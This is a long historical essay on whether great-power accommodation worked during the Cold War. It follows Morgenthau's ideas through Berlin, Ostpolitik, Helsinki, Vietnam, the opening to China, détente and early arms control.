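According to Trachtenberg's chapter *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010), Kennedy was willing to recognise the Soviet Union's special position in Eastern Europe and keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power if the Soviets accepted the status quo in Berlin. This offer was close to Morgenthau's model. But the Soviet leaders concluded that Kennedy was making concessions because he feared war, and they kept up the crisis to see what more they could get. A reasonable offer made under threat can persuade a rival that threats work, even if the rival's aims are limited.

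East German forces began closing the border with barbed wire on the night of 12 August 1961. Kennedy reportedly told an aide that a wall was a lot better than a war. The Western powers protested but left the Wall alone because it stood on Eastern territory. At least 140 people died at it over the next 28 years. The Wall also stopped the mass flight of East Germans, which had been Khrushchev's most urgent reason for trying to force the Western powers out of Berlin.

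Accounts centred on the great powers tend to leave out the East Germans. According to the preface to *Between Containment and Rollback*, many historians unconsciously treated East Germany as having no will of its own. Yet the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, pressed Khrushchev to close the border. Ulbricht's influence had limits, since he also wanted a separate peace treaty that would give him control of the access routes, and Khrushchev refused.

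Morgenthau changed his advice during the Berlin crisis. *No Bold Words*, a review of his work, quotes his view in 1961 that the American presence in West Berlin was not itself open to bargaining, only its "modalities". He added that Washington could accept East Germany only in ways that did not contradict its stated commitment to German unity. In *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in Partisan Review, Morgenthau (1962) treated that commitment as a danger.

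Morgenthau argued that the Soviet Union regarded the military line of 1945 as a permanent boundary, while the West called it provisional. Khrushchev had raised the Berlin issue to make the West recognise the line. Western governments knew that they could not unite Germany or recover the land that Poland had gained from it without a victorious war or irresistible pressure on Moscow. They went on promising both because West Germany had joined NATO on that understanding. Morgenthau feared that West Germans might turn to the Soviet Union once they saw that the alliance could not keep these promises.

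Others thought recognition was the greater risk. According to *Three Challenges to the West*, an essay of the period, accepting partition as permanent would discourage West Berliners, who were sustained by the hope of reunification. Both fears proved exaggerated. Willy Brandt, the mayor of West Berlin when the Wall went up, became chancellor in 1969 and negotiated recognition himself, and West Germany stayed in NATO.

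### Trachtenberg's settlement of 1963

Trachtenberg thinks the main questions were settled well before Brandt took office. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), and again in *My Story* (2021), he asks why a divided Europe was not stable from 1945, even though neither superpower would go to war to change the regimes on the other's side of the line. He concludes that the danger came from the one exception to the rule that each side ran its own half. The Soviet Union would not give the Western powers a free hand in western Germany, because it feared a strong German state, above all one with nuclear weapons.

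On this view, Moscow used Berlin largely to press the West about Germany. Eisenhower had alarmed Moscow by wanting the Europeans to take over their own defence, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Kennedy reversed the policy. By the end of 1963 American troops looked set to stay in Germany, West Germany had signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests, and Khrushchev had stopped threatening Berlin. These developments fitted together, though no one signed a general settlement. Some people saw at the time that the alliance also restrained West Germany. Dissent's *The So-Called Berlin Question* describes NATO as an obstacle to German territorial claims and a reassurance to Germany's Slav neighbours.

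Part of the evidence against a settlement in 1963 is what governments did next. Plans for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German crews survived into the mid-1960s. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. According to *Trading Power*, a history of West German foreign policy from 1963 to 1975, the country's renunciation of military power was neither inevitable nor linear. In 1963 its government also still refused to recognise East Germany or the Polish border. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, was cautious when he signed the test ban in Moscow in August 1963. Time's *Cold War* quotes him saying that the treaty's historic importance "depends upon what follows".

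*Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses Trachtenberg's later essays. Richard Betts questions the puzzle itself, asking why anyone should have expected the two sides to accept the division of Europe, since both cared about how the world should be organised as well as about stability. He also calls West Berlin a "structural time bomb". Robert Jervis is sceptical of Trachtenberg's habit of finding a coherent policy behind every move, because leaders often improvise. Stephen Schuker and Jost Dülffer question whether historians have enough documents to be confident of many of Trachtenberg's arguments.

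Trachtenberg's date is a good one for the end of the serious danger of war over Germany, because no later dispute over Berlin was nearly as dangerous as those of 1948 and 1961. But it is too early for a settlement in Morgenthau's sense, in which the rivals openly accept each other's vital interests.

### The treaties of 1970 to 1972

Brandt provided most of what was missing. His Ostpolitik, or eastern policy, rested on the idea that West Germany could improve life in the divided country only if it first accepted that division. In the Moscow Treaty of August 1970, West Germany and the Soviet Union renounced force and called all existing frontiers in Europe inviolable, including the one between the two German states. In December Brandt signed a treaty in Warsaw that recognised Poland's western border on the Oder and Neisse rivers and with it the loss of nearly a quarter of Germany's prewar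 territory. The Basic Treaty of December 1972 established formal relations with East Germany, though the two states exchanged "permanent missions" instead of embassies.

Brandt kept the goal of German unity. His government handed the Soviet foreign ministry a letter stating that the Moscow Treaty did not conflict with working for a peace in which Germans could freely choose to reunite. Each side could then tell its own people what it needed to, as Kennedy and Khrushchev had in 1962.

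Brandt would not ask parliament to ratify the Moscow Treaty until Berlin was secure. In the Four Power Agreement of September 1971, the Soviet Union guaranteed unimpeded civilian traffic to West Berlin, and the Western powers agreed that the western sectors were not a constituent part of West Germany. The four governments still disagreed about Berlin's legal status, so they left it out of the text and referred only to "the relevant area". The agreement fits Morgenthau's fifth rule, since both sides set aside a legal claim to obtain something useful.

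The diplomacy was also the kind he recommended. While the official talks went on, Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr met the American and Soviet ambassadors privately and worked out the main terms. The results were public, and West Germans fought over them. "Success or failure?" (Wettig, Walden and Jaene 1971), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, is a debate between the policy's supporters and opponents. In April 1972 the opposition came within two votes of bringing Brandt down, and he won the election that November with the treaties as a central issue. The April vote was not entirely fair, because the East German secret police had bribed at least one opposition deputy beforehand.

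Morgenthau was surprisingly critical of détente, the negotiated easing of US-Soviet relations. On American television in late 1973 he argued that only the Soviets had so far benefited from it, according to JTA's *Morgenthau Predicts Israel's Demise*. The Berlin agreement is evidence against him, because it gave the West secure access to a city it could not have defended, while the Soviets gained recognition of a frontier that nobody was going to move.

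### Helsinki and the Sonnenfeldt remarks

The Soviet Union also wanted a general conference to confirm the results of the war. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 33 European states, the United States and Canada signed the Helsinki Final Act. It was a political declaration, not a treaty. It had sections, which diplomats called baskets, on security, economic cooperation and humanitarian matters such as family reunions, travel and the flow of information.

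The security section declared frontiers inviolable but, at West German insistence, allowed governments to change them peacefully and by agreement. A confidential NATO paper noted that the Warsaw Pact countries, except Romania, presented the principles on frontiers and non-intervention as legalising the postwar borders and regimes, and hardly mentioned peaceful change. The humanitarian section, known as the third basket, owed more to the West Europeans than to Washington. In May 1974, Sonnenfeldt and Hartman advised Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the United States could not "deliver" its allies on the third basket but would help to find a compromise (*Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Kissinger*, 1974).

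Many Americans thought Helsinki had handed Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union, and the Sonnenfeldt affair seemed to prove it. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's closest adviser on Soviet affairs, spoke privately to American ambassadors in Europe on 14 December 1975. On 22 March 1976 the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak reported that he had advocated an "organic union" between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

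According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting of European Chiefs of Mission Conference* (1975), however, Sonnenfeldt told the ambassadors that only military power held the Soviet bloc together. He thought this "unnatural" relationship might explode and cause a third world war, and considered it a greater danger to peace than the conflict between East and West. He therefore wanted the United States to help make the relationship "organic" by supporting East Europeans' wish for more autonomy "within the context of a strong Soviet geopolitical influence". He cited Poland and Hungary as countries that had won some freedom without provoking Moscow. He also insisted that Helsinki had not recognised Soviet hegemony.

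Sonnenfeldt called his aim the "Finlandization" of Eastern Europe. When one ambassador objected that Finland was a real democracy, Sonnenfeldt answered that he used the word only "in the security of this room". Another ambassador, Richard Davies, remarked that East Europeans resented being told to be communists but not their security relationship with the Soviet Union. A security relationship without imposed communism would have been a sphere of influence as Churchill apparently understood it in 1944. Sonnenfeldt thought the independence of Yugoslavia, which lay between the spheres, was close to a vital Western interest, but he warned that the Soviet Union would see an attempt to draw Yugoslavia westwards as a threat to its own vital interests.

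The private argument was better than the public one that followed. According to a press briefing in the Ford Library, the State Department refused to release the record on the day the column appeared, so the columnists' version stood. Ronald Reagan, who was challenging President Ford for the Republican nomination, told television viewers that Sonnenfeldt wanted the captive nations to give up their claim to sovereignty. The Indian journalist Girilal Jain, in *Freezing the Status Quo*, took the leak as confirmation that Kissinger still respected Soviet interests in Eastern Europe. The speculation also put the Polish government in an awkward position, according to Długołęcki's *The Sonnenfeldt Doctrine*.

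That October Ford said in a televised debate that there was no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, and he lost the election a month later. Arthur Hartman, who chaired the London meeting, had ended it by warning that even convincing analysis could not replace broad public support. A tacit sphere of influence lets a democratic government avoid defending its policy in public, but voters then have no reason to accept the policy when they learn of it.

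### What Helsinki did to the Soviet sphere

The Soviet newspapers printed the Final Act in full, and citizens began to quote it. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations of its humanitarian promises. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents, including the playwright Václav Havel, cited the Act in Charter 77, a petition for their government to keep commitments it had already signed. Helsinki gave them a legal argument that Dubček had lacked in 1968.

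The authorities suppressed these groups with little difficulty. Orlov spent years in a labour camp and in exile, Havel went to prison, and the Moscow group dissolved in 1982. But the Final Act also provided for follow-up meetings, held in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna, where Western diplomats could raise such cases by name. The Soviet government could no longer easily call this interference in its internal affairs, since it had signed the Act.

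Helsinki weakened communist governments' claim to rule as they pleased, but it did not remove any Soviet troops. Sonnenfeldt had told the ambassadors that change was inevitable within a hundred years. It came in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev made the decisive choice to let allied governments fall without using force. Economic failure, the strength of the Polish opposition and his own convictions explain more of that choice than the Helsinki agreement, signed fourteen years earlier.

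Germany united in October 1990 peacefully and by agreement, as the Final Act allowed. The accommodation of the 1970s therefore did not make the division of Europe permanent, though both its critics and the Soviet leaders had expected it to. It may have made the division easier to end, because West Germans had spent twenty years showing their neighbours that they would not use force to change their borders.

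Trachtenberg argues in his 2025 interviews that in February 1990 the American and West German foreign ministers gave Moscow clear but unwritten assurances that NATO would not expand eastwards. He thinks both men meant what they said, and that their governments dropped the assurances once Soviet power had declined so far that they no longer needed to make concessions to get what they wanted. Others dispute that the assurances covered anything beyond East Germany. Trachtenberg doubts that a written promise would have made much difference. United Germany confirmed its border with Poland by treaty in November 1990, and the border has lasted, but by then no German government wanted to move it.

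## Did accommodation work outside Europe?

The armies of 1945 had drawn a line across Europe long before diplomats agreed to one. Few such lines existed in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, where new states were replacing the European empires. The United States and the Soviet Union competed there for the allegiance of governments and rebel movements, some of which changed sides. Morgenthau's method had one great success outside Europe, the American opening to China in 1971 and 1972. Its worst failures were the Vietnam War, which he opposed, and the collapse of détente, which he had partly expected.

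### Why Asia was harder

In "Vietnam and the National Interest" (*New York Times Magazine*, 18 April 1965), Morgenthau argued that containment had succeeded in Europe and failed elsewhere because the threats and the societies facing them differed. Western Europe, an old civilisation only temporarily weak, had faced a military threat from the Red Army. In Asia and the Middle East the threat was political, and weak governments gave communists an opportunity that military alliances could not remove. The Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance of Middle Eastern states, had not kept Soviet influence out of Egypt, and SEATO, the alliance for Southeast Asia, had not affected Chinese influence in Indonesia or Pakistan.

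The second reason was China, which Morgenthau considered the dominant power in Asia even while it was poor. Its predominance rested on its population, position and civilisation, and on its neighbours' memory of its past power. He argued that arming South Vietnam and Thailand would not contain this influence, just as Chinese weapons for Nicaragua and Costa Rica would not contain American influence in the Western Hemisphere.

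The United States also had trouble competing for allegiance. Morgenthau wrote in 1975 that its opponents had taken its old arguments against colonialism and exploitation and used them against it. He said it had no answer because it was defending the status quo in the name of anti-communism.

Asia had some dividing lines, but governments discovered where they lay by fighting. In January 1950 Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter that ran through Japan and the Philippines and left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and Truman decided to defend South Korea after all. When American troops then advanced towards the Chinese border, China entered the war. The 1953 armistice line has held since.

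Neutrality on the Austrian model also failed in Laos. Fourteen governments agreed at Geneva in 1962 that the country would be neutral and that foreign troops would leave. North Vietnam kept thousands of soldiers there to protect its supply route to the south, and the United States armed a secret force against them. Unlike Austria, Laos had no single government in control of the whole country, and its neighbours were fighting a war across it.

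### The case against the Vietnam War

Vietnam was also divided by a line, but the Geneva agreements of 1954 set it at the 17th parallel only until elections planned for 1956. Ngo Dinh Diem, the American-backed leader in the south, refused to hold them, and by 1960 he faced an armed revolt led by communists, whom the Americans called the Vietcong. In early 1965 President Johnson began bombing North Vietnam and sent the first combat troops to the south.

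Morgenthau thought that a country unable to live with Chinese predominance would have to destroy Chinese power itself, which meant conquering China with millions of soldiers. He granted that the few Americans who wanted such a war had logic on their side, but no American military leader had ever recommended it. The alternative was accommodation, which in Asia meant four things:

1. The United States would accept China's political and cultural predominance on the Asian mainland as a fact of life.
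2. It would end the military containment of China along its borders.
3. It would strengthen uncommitted Asian nations by non-military means.
4. It would judge each communist government in Asia by its bearing on American interests and power, and ignore its doctrine.

Morgenthau expected China's sphere of influence to be loose. He wrote that for more than a thousand years China's neighbours had been legally independent but in practice dependent on it to varying degrees, with the conquest of Tibet the only exception. This understated China's use of force. Ming armies occupied Vietnam for twenty years in the fifteenth century, and Morgenthau himself called China the hereditary enemy of Vietnam in the next part of his argument.

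Morgenthau argued that it was an error to treat communism as one power. He distinguished communist governments that followed Moscow (Poland), followed Beijing (Albania), straddled the two (Romania) or followed neither (Yugoslavia). Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, had won power with his own army, as Tito had in Yugoslavia, and Morgenthau thought he would become a Chinese satellite only if the United States forced him to. Morgenthau therefore proposed a face-saving agreement, a withdrawal in stages, and elections throughout Vietnam. He expected the elections to produce a "Titoist" government, communist but independent of Beijing, which the Soviet Union would help to support against China.

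That September, in The New York Review of Books, Morgenthau explained why the government neither won nor left. A nation's prestige is its reputation for power, and American officials feared that retreat would destroy it. He replied that France had gained prestige by leaving Indochina and Algeria, and that the Bay of Pigs had done little lasting harm to the United States. He thought officials were mostly protecting their own reputations at home. They had got into the position his sixth rule of diplomacy warns against.

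Advancing was no easier, because the bombing had to hurt North Vietnam enough to bring it to the conference table but not enough to bring its whole army into the war. Morgenthau compared this with Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister of 1935, who according to Churchill had declared that sanctions on Italy meant war, resolved that there must be no war, and decided on sanctions. The early results were poor. Morgenthau cited a newspaper report that eight heavy-bomber raids on the southern jungle had produced three proven enemy dead. The Wilson Quarterly's *Misadventure Revisited* describes a similar bind, in which Washington had long wanted to prevent a communist takeover and stay out of a major Asian war, but by 1965 could no longer do both.

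Morgenthau also objected to the war on moral grounds. He argued that when the population supports guerrillas, or at least does not oppose them, an army can defeat them only by killing indiscriminately, and that this would ruin the example Americans had meant to set for the world. Reichwein (2011), in *Rethinking Morgenthau in the German Context*, finds that his emphasis moved from power to morality in the late 1960s. But Morgenthau had already made the full moral argument in his September 1965 article, so only its prominence changed.

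### What his critics answered

McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, debated Morgenthau on television on 21 June 1965 and attacked his past predictions. Bundy recalled that in 1961 Morgenthau had thought communist control of Laos practically certain. Morgenthau conceded that he might have been wrong about Laos, but said this did not make him wrong about Vietnam. Bundy also disputed Morgenthau's claim that about 30 per cent of South Vietnamese recruits deserted. Morgenthau later wrote that a higher official source had since put the figure at 50 per cent. The administration monitored Morgenthau's activities and tried to discredit him, according to Reichwein, and he lost his post as a government adviser.

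A reader of The New York Review of Books made the more serious objection that China's recent conduct refuted Morgenthau's premises, and compared him with the isolationists of 1939. China had just published a manifesto calling on revolutionaries to "surround the cities" and had sent India an ultimatum while India was at war with Pakistan. The reader assumed that China's actions would match its language. But China let the ultimatum lapse within days, and in the same manifesto it had told foreign revolutionaries to rely mainly on their own efforts.

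The administration's best argument was that Hanoi controlled the revolt. Morgenthau held that it had begun in the south, out of hatred for Diem, and that the Vietcong still had some independence from Hanoi. He was right about the hatred, but the party leadership in Hanoi had authorised armed struggle in 1959 and directed the founding of the Vietcong's political front in 1960, so the administration was closer to the truth than he allowed. This weakens his account of the war's origins more than his advice, because a rebellion with both strong local support and a determined neighbour behind it was even harder to defeat.

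### What followed after 1975

Morgenthau accurately forecast how the Vietnam War would end. In *The New Escalation In Vietnam* (May 1972), he argued that Nguyen Van Thieu, the South Vietnamese president, could never survive on his own, so keeping him in power forced the United States to escalate. That November, in *Kissinger's Next Test*, he described the American aim as a "decent interval" between withdrawal and a communist victory. The draft peace agreement left about 150,000 North Vietnamese troops in the south, and he thought it was virtually certain to doom Thieu. The parties signed the agreement in January 1973, and Saigon fell in April 1975.

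Cambodia and Laos also came under communist rule that year, so Bundy's example weakened his argument. But Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines did not, although many officials had predicted they would. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, credited the American war with giving these countries time to grow stronger. He may have been partly right, but the Indonesian army destroyed the region's largest communist party in 1965 and 1966 for domestic reasons.

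Events also confirmed Morgenthau's doubts about communist unity. Vietnam invaded communist Cambodia in December 1978 to overthrow the Chinese-backed Khmer Rouge, and China attacked Vietnam two months later. Because China then wanted Thailand's help against Vietnam, it cut its aid to the Thai communists, which did more for Thailand's security than SEATO had.

He was wrong to say that a communist Vietnam would not harm American interests at all. Vietnam signed a treaty with Moscow in November 1978 and let the Soviet navy use the former American base at Cam Ranh Bay. He had also named Cambodia as a country that lived peacefully in China's shadow, yet the Khmer Rouge killed one and a half to two million people there between 1975 and 1979. The communist victory was also a disaster for many Vietnamese. The new rulers sent hundreds of thousands to prison camps, and about 800,000 people escaped by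 sea.

These losses do not show that continuing the war would have been better. The United States fought for eight more years after Morgenthau's article, lost some 58,000 soldiers and got an outcome no better than the one he had proposed to accept. That was a much greater setback than the loss of Cam Ranh Bay.

### The opening to China

Nixon did with China roughly what Morgenthau had recommended in 1965, though for reasons that had more to do with the Soviet Union. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and China's leaders feared a larger Soviet attack. Nixon wanted help in leaving Vietnam and a stronger position in talks with the Soviets. Kissinger, his national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

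The greatest obstacle was Taiwan. The Nationalist government had ruled the island since losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, and it claimed to be the government of all China. The United States recognised it and had a treaty to defend it, while Beijing regarded the island as a rebel province. Neither Mao nor Nixon could give way completely, because Mao had fought a civil war over who should govern China and Nixon could not abandon an ally while asking others to trust American promises.

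Kissinger first offered a conventional text that stressed common ground, but Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, insisted that the two governments state their differences openly. Each side therefore set out its views in separate paragraphs of the Shanghai Communiqué of 28 February 1972. China declared that Taiwan was a Chinese province, that its "liberation" was an internal matter, and that American forces had to leave. The United States acknowledged that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it, and did not challenge this position. It reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement by the Chinese themselves, accepted the withdrawal of its forces as an ultimate objective, and said it would meanwhile reduce them "as the tension in the area diminishes".

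The wording worked because Beijing and the Nationalists agreed that there was only one China and disagreed about who governed it. The Americans could report this shared belief without endorsing either government. Mao obtained an American statement that the United States would not contest his claim, and the prospect of a troop withdrawal. Nixon kept the embassy in Taipei and the defence treaty, and promised no date for the withdrawal. The phrase about tension also gave China a reason to help end the Vietnam War, since most of the American troops on Taiwan were there to support the war.

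Leaving the dispute over Taiwan open was safer than settling it, because neither side had to surrender something its leaders called vital. Each government had only to refrain from acting on its claim for the time being, and could tell its supporters that it had conceded nothing of principle. As in Cuba, part of the bargain was private. Nixon told Zhou that he accepted the principle of one China and would not support Taiwanese independence.

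In the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, the United States acknowledged that "all Chinese" on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. The people of Taiwan had no say in this formula. State Department officials pointed out that not everyone on the island identified as Chinese or wanted to belong to China, but the phrase "all Chinese" stayed in. Taiwan was then under martial law, so its people could not safely object. It has since become a democracy in which many voters reject the belief that the communiqué described as shared. The formula has nonetheless lasted more than fifty years. When the United States recognised Beijing in 1979, Congress passed a law providing for continued arms sales to Taiwan. The island remains the most dangerous dispute between the two governments, which now also negotiate over advanced AI.

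Nixon did best on the last of Morgenthau's four points, since he judged Mao's government by its foreign policy rather than by its doctrine. He also began to dismantle the military containment of China, but he did not accept Chinese predominance in Asia. Both governments declared that neither should seek hegemony there and that each opposed any other country that did, which everyone understood to mean the Soviet Union. Accommodation with China was thus partly an alignment against a third power, which made it easier than accommodation with Moscow.

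The opening to China helped Nixon leave Vietnam. Morgenthau argued that the settlement could not have succeeded without tacit Soviet and Chinese support, which both powers gave in return for normal relations and trade. In May 1972 Nixon mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, where Soviet ships unloaded, but Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later.

### The Basic Principles of 1972

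At that meeting, the two leaders signed the first agreements to limit nuclear arms and, on 29 May, twelve Basic Principles of Relations. They agreed that in the nuclear age there was no alternative to "peaceful coexistence", and that ideological differences were no obstacle to normal relations. They promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and to show restraint, and recognised that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims. They also promised to respect each other's security interests on the basis of equality.

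This looked like Morgenthau's programme in treaty language, but the governments understood the main phrases differently.

| Phrase | American reading | Soviet reading |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful coexistence | General restraint, including in the new states | No war between the great powers, while the struggle between social systems continues |
| Equality | Similar duties of restraint | Recognition as an equal, with a part in settling every major regional dispute |
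| No unilateral advantage | No exploiting of regional wars | No excluding of Moscow from regions it cares about |

Brezhnev openly told a party congress in 1976 that détente did not abolish the laws of class struggle. According to the Virginia Quarterly Review, the West saw lower tension as an end in itself, while Moscow saw it as a means of competing without provoking a violent Western response. *Detente*, a CIA analysis of Kremlin opinion, reports that sceptics there cited the overthrow of Salvador Allende, Chile's Marxist president, and unilateral American moves in the Middle East as proof that détente had tied Moscow's hands. Jain, in *Super-Power Detente. Myth and Reality*, adds that influential members of the leadership feared détente would encourage dissent at home and in Eastern Europe.

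In the Shanghai Communiqué, Zhou and Kissinger recorded their disagreement over Taiwan, and each knew what the other would tolerate there. Ambiguity served both sides because neither had to do anything new. In the Basic Principles, Brezhnev and Nixon instead agreed on language covering the whole world and postponed the argument over what it required. That ambiguity let each government expect conduct that the other had never promised.

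### From the Middle East to Afghanistan

According to an article published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, Kissinger reportedly said early in Nixon's presidency that if the Middle East, Vietnam and Berlin could be "eliminated as tension points", no other foreseeable quarrel was likely to cause a nuclear confrontation. By the summer of 1973 there were agreements on Berlin and Vietnam but not on the Middle East.

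Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Soviet leaders had learned of the attack a few days earlier and had not told Washington, though Brezhnev had warned Nixon in June that war was likely. Both powers flew weapons to their allies. They arranged a ceasefire together, but Israeli troops then encircled an Egyptian army. On 24 October Brezhnev proposed sending a joint force and said he might have to act alone. The United States put its forces, including nuclear ones, on worldwide alert that night. Brezhnev dropped the idea, and Washington made Israel let supplies through to the Egyptians.

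The New Republic's *Russian Roulette* concluded that Moscow had put its position in the Middle East ahead of détente. Washington did the same. Kissinger negotiated the troop withdrawals that followed largely without the Soviet Union, and in 1976 Egypt ended its treaty with Moscow. Brezhnev could fairly call this a unilateral advantage. Morgenthau described the aim of American policy as "to diminish or eliminate the Soviet Union in the Middle East", according to JTA's *Morgenthau Kissinger's Mission in Moscow Is to Enlist Soviet Support*.

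The next conflict was in Angola, where three movements fought for power as Portugal gave up its colony in 1975. The Soviet Union armed one of them, the CIA and South Africa supported the other two, and Cuba sent troops, eventually about 36,000. In December the US Senate voted to cut off covert aid, and the Soviet-backed movement won. Cuba seems to have sent its first troops on its own initiative, so Angola was partly a case of an ally deciding for a great power.

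In 1977 Somalia, a Soviet ally, invaded the Ogaden region of Ethiopia. Moscow changed sides, flew in arms and helped some 15,000 Cubans drive the Somalis out. American officials saw another Soviet advance, though Ethiopia was defending its recognised border and its forces stopped there. In a speech at the Naval Academy in June 1978, President Carter attacked Soviet and Cuban military involvement in Africa. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente*, the Soviet party newspaper Pravda replied that some groups in Washington wanted to undermine détente and return to the Cold War.

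Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979, killed its communist leader and installed another. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the second nuclear arms treaty, restricted grain sales and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The Soviet leaders saw the invasion as protecting a communist government on their border, as they had done in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. But the West had tacitly accepted Soviet control of those two countries and had never accepted it in Afghanistan, so the invasion looked to Carter like a move towards the oil of the Persian Gulf.

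Kissinger (1982), in *The Detente Dilemma*, blamed Vietnam and Watergate for the failure. He had meant détente to combine resistance to Soviet expansion with negotiation, but Vietnam made Americans recoil from commitments abroad and Watergate weakened the presidency. His explanation fits Angola well, since Congress took away the means to resist there. It fits Ethiopia less well, because firmer resistance there would have meant helping the invader. It also omits his own part in pushing Moscow aside in the Middle East.

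### Morgenthau's judgement of détente

In the early 1970s Morgenthau was cautiously optimistic. According to Lebow, the fifth edition of *Politics Among Nations* gave two reasons: ideological confrontation had declined, and the United States and the Soviet Union had in practice accepted the division of Europe, which he thought had ended the Cold War there. After the October war of 1973, he complained that Americans were "blinded by detente". JTA reports that when someone asked him to speak on the subject, he said he "would have to make a speech about nothing".

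He meant that "détente" described only a mood until one listed the points of tension and checked what had happened to each. By this test, détente was real in Berlin and Germany but little more than a word in the Middle East, because neither power had accepted the other's position there. This was the same demand for a political settlement that he had made in the 1950s.

Morgenthau had already set a second condition in "The Danger of Détente", published on 1 October 1973, while the Soviet press was denouncing the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov. He doubted that the United States could have a stable relation with a government that cut its people off from outside opinion and recognised none of the shared standards behind the old balance of power. This doubt is in some tension with his first rule of diplomacy. It also gave some support to people whose methods he disliked. Clardy's *A Fear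 and Loathing of Detente* describes critics on the right who called détente a new form of appeasement, and Morgenthau (1975) complained that compromise was habitually dismissed in that way.

Senator Henry Jackson tested moral pressure by tying trade benefits for the Soviet Union to its citizens' right to emigrate. According to Kissinger, quiet diplomacy had raised Jewish emigration from 400 a year in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973 and had obtained a promise of 45,000, but Jackson demanded 100,000. Congress passed his amendment in December 1974. Moscow rejected the trade agreement, and emigration fell to about 13,000 the next year. The public demand that Moscow change its conduct at home achieved less than private bargaining had, though Kissinger had a strong interest in presenting events that way.

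The record more strongly supports Morgenthau's demand for a settlement than his demand for shared morals. West Germany and the Soviet Union had little more in common morally in 1980 than in 1970. Yet the Berlin agreement held through the Afghan war, and in November 1981 West German companies signed a contract to buy Soviet gas delivered through a new pipeline.

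## Did negotiation reduce the nuclear danger?

Détente produced the first ceilings on the superpowers' long-range nuclear missiles. Morgenthau had long argued that such limits were unlikely because rivals would not disarm until they had settled the quarrel that made them arm. *Politics Among Nations* cites both successes and failures. In 1817 Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, and the limit lasted because neither came to want a war over Canada. The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1934 spent much of its time on ratios of weapons. But France wanted to keep the superiority that protected the peace terms of 1919, Germany wanted equality so that it could change them, and no ratio could satisfy both.

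The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed for a similar reason. In 1946 the American delegate to the UN, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority over all dangerous atomic activity, and said the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, so each side's plan would have favored that side during the transition.

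Morgenthau repeated his argument in a lecture at Harvard in the summer of 1960. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Morgenthau Connects Disarmament With Solution of Political Conflicts*, he said that disarmament would be possible only when the two sides no longer feared each other, and that disarmament conferences had become "a kind of ritual". But he also said that nuclear weapons gave the rivals a "community of interests", because neither could gain by destroying itself along with its enemy. If both had attack forces that the other could not destroy, they might keep their armaments within reasonable limits. He saw some hope in the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, which he took as a sign that the two governments could reach limited technical agreements.

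The two claims are compatible because one concerns disarmament and the other arms control. Disarmament reduces or abolishes weapons to end an arms race, while arms control only regulates the race so that it is less likely to end in war. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made the same point in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* quotes their view that arms control rests on "the recognition of the common interest", even between potential enemies.

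Some critics rejected Morgenthau's starting point and held that weapons themselves cause tension. Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, an attack on the realists from early in Kennedy's presidency, claimed that disarmament had made their accumulated lore irrelevant. The Cuban crisis soon gave the critics a good example, since the two governments nearly fought over the missiles. But Khrushchev had sent them because of an existing rivalry, so weapons and tension each contributed to the other.

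### The agreements of the 1960s

In October 1962 one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington. It used teleprinters because a written message is harder to misunderstand than a telephone call through an interpreter. Johnson used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, he told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards it were going to help the crew.

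American, British and Soviet negotiators concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1963, after ten days of talks, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Governments had been discussing a complete ban since 1958, but seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The negotiators therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's borders.

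The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, though France and China did not sign and went on testing in the open air. It did little to slow the arms race, and the United States and the Soviet Union set off more than a thousand further nuclear explosions underground.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aimed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. Five states had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty let them keep their weapons but obliged them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire the bomb and to accept international inspection. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North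 Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The superpowers could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fairly easily because it mainly restricted other countries. The historian James Cameron argues that arms control served their joint interest in dominating the international system, which Washington had to balance against its promises to protect its allies. Those promises also help explain the treaty's success, since West Germany and Japan had less need for their own bombs while American weapons protected them.

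### SALT I in numbers

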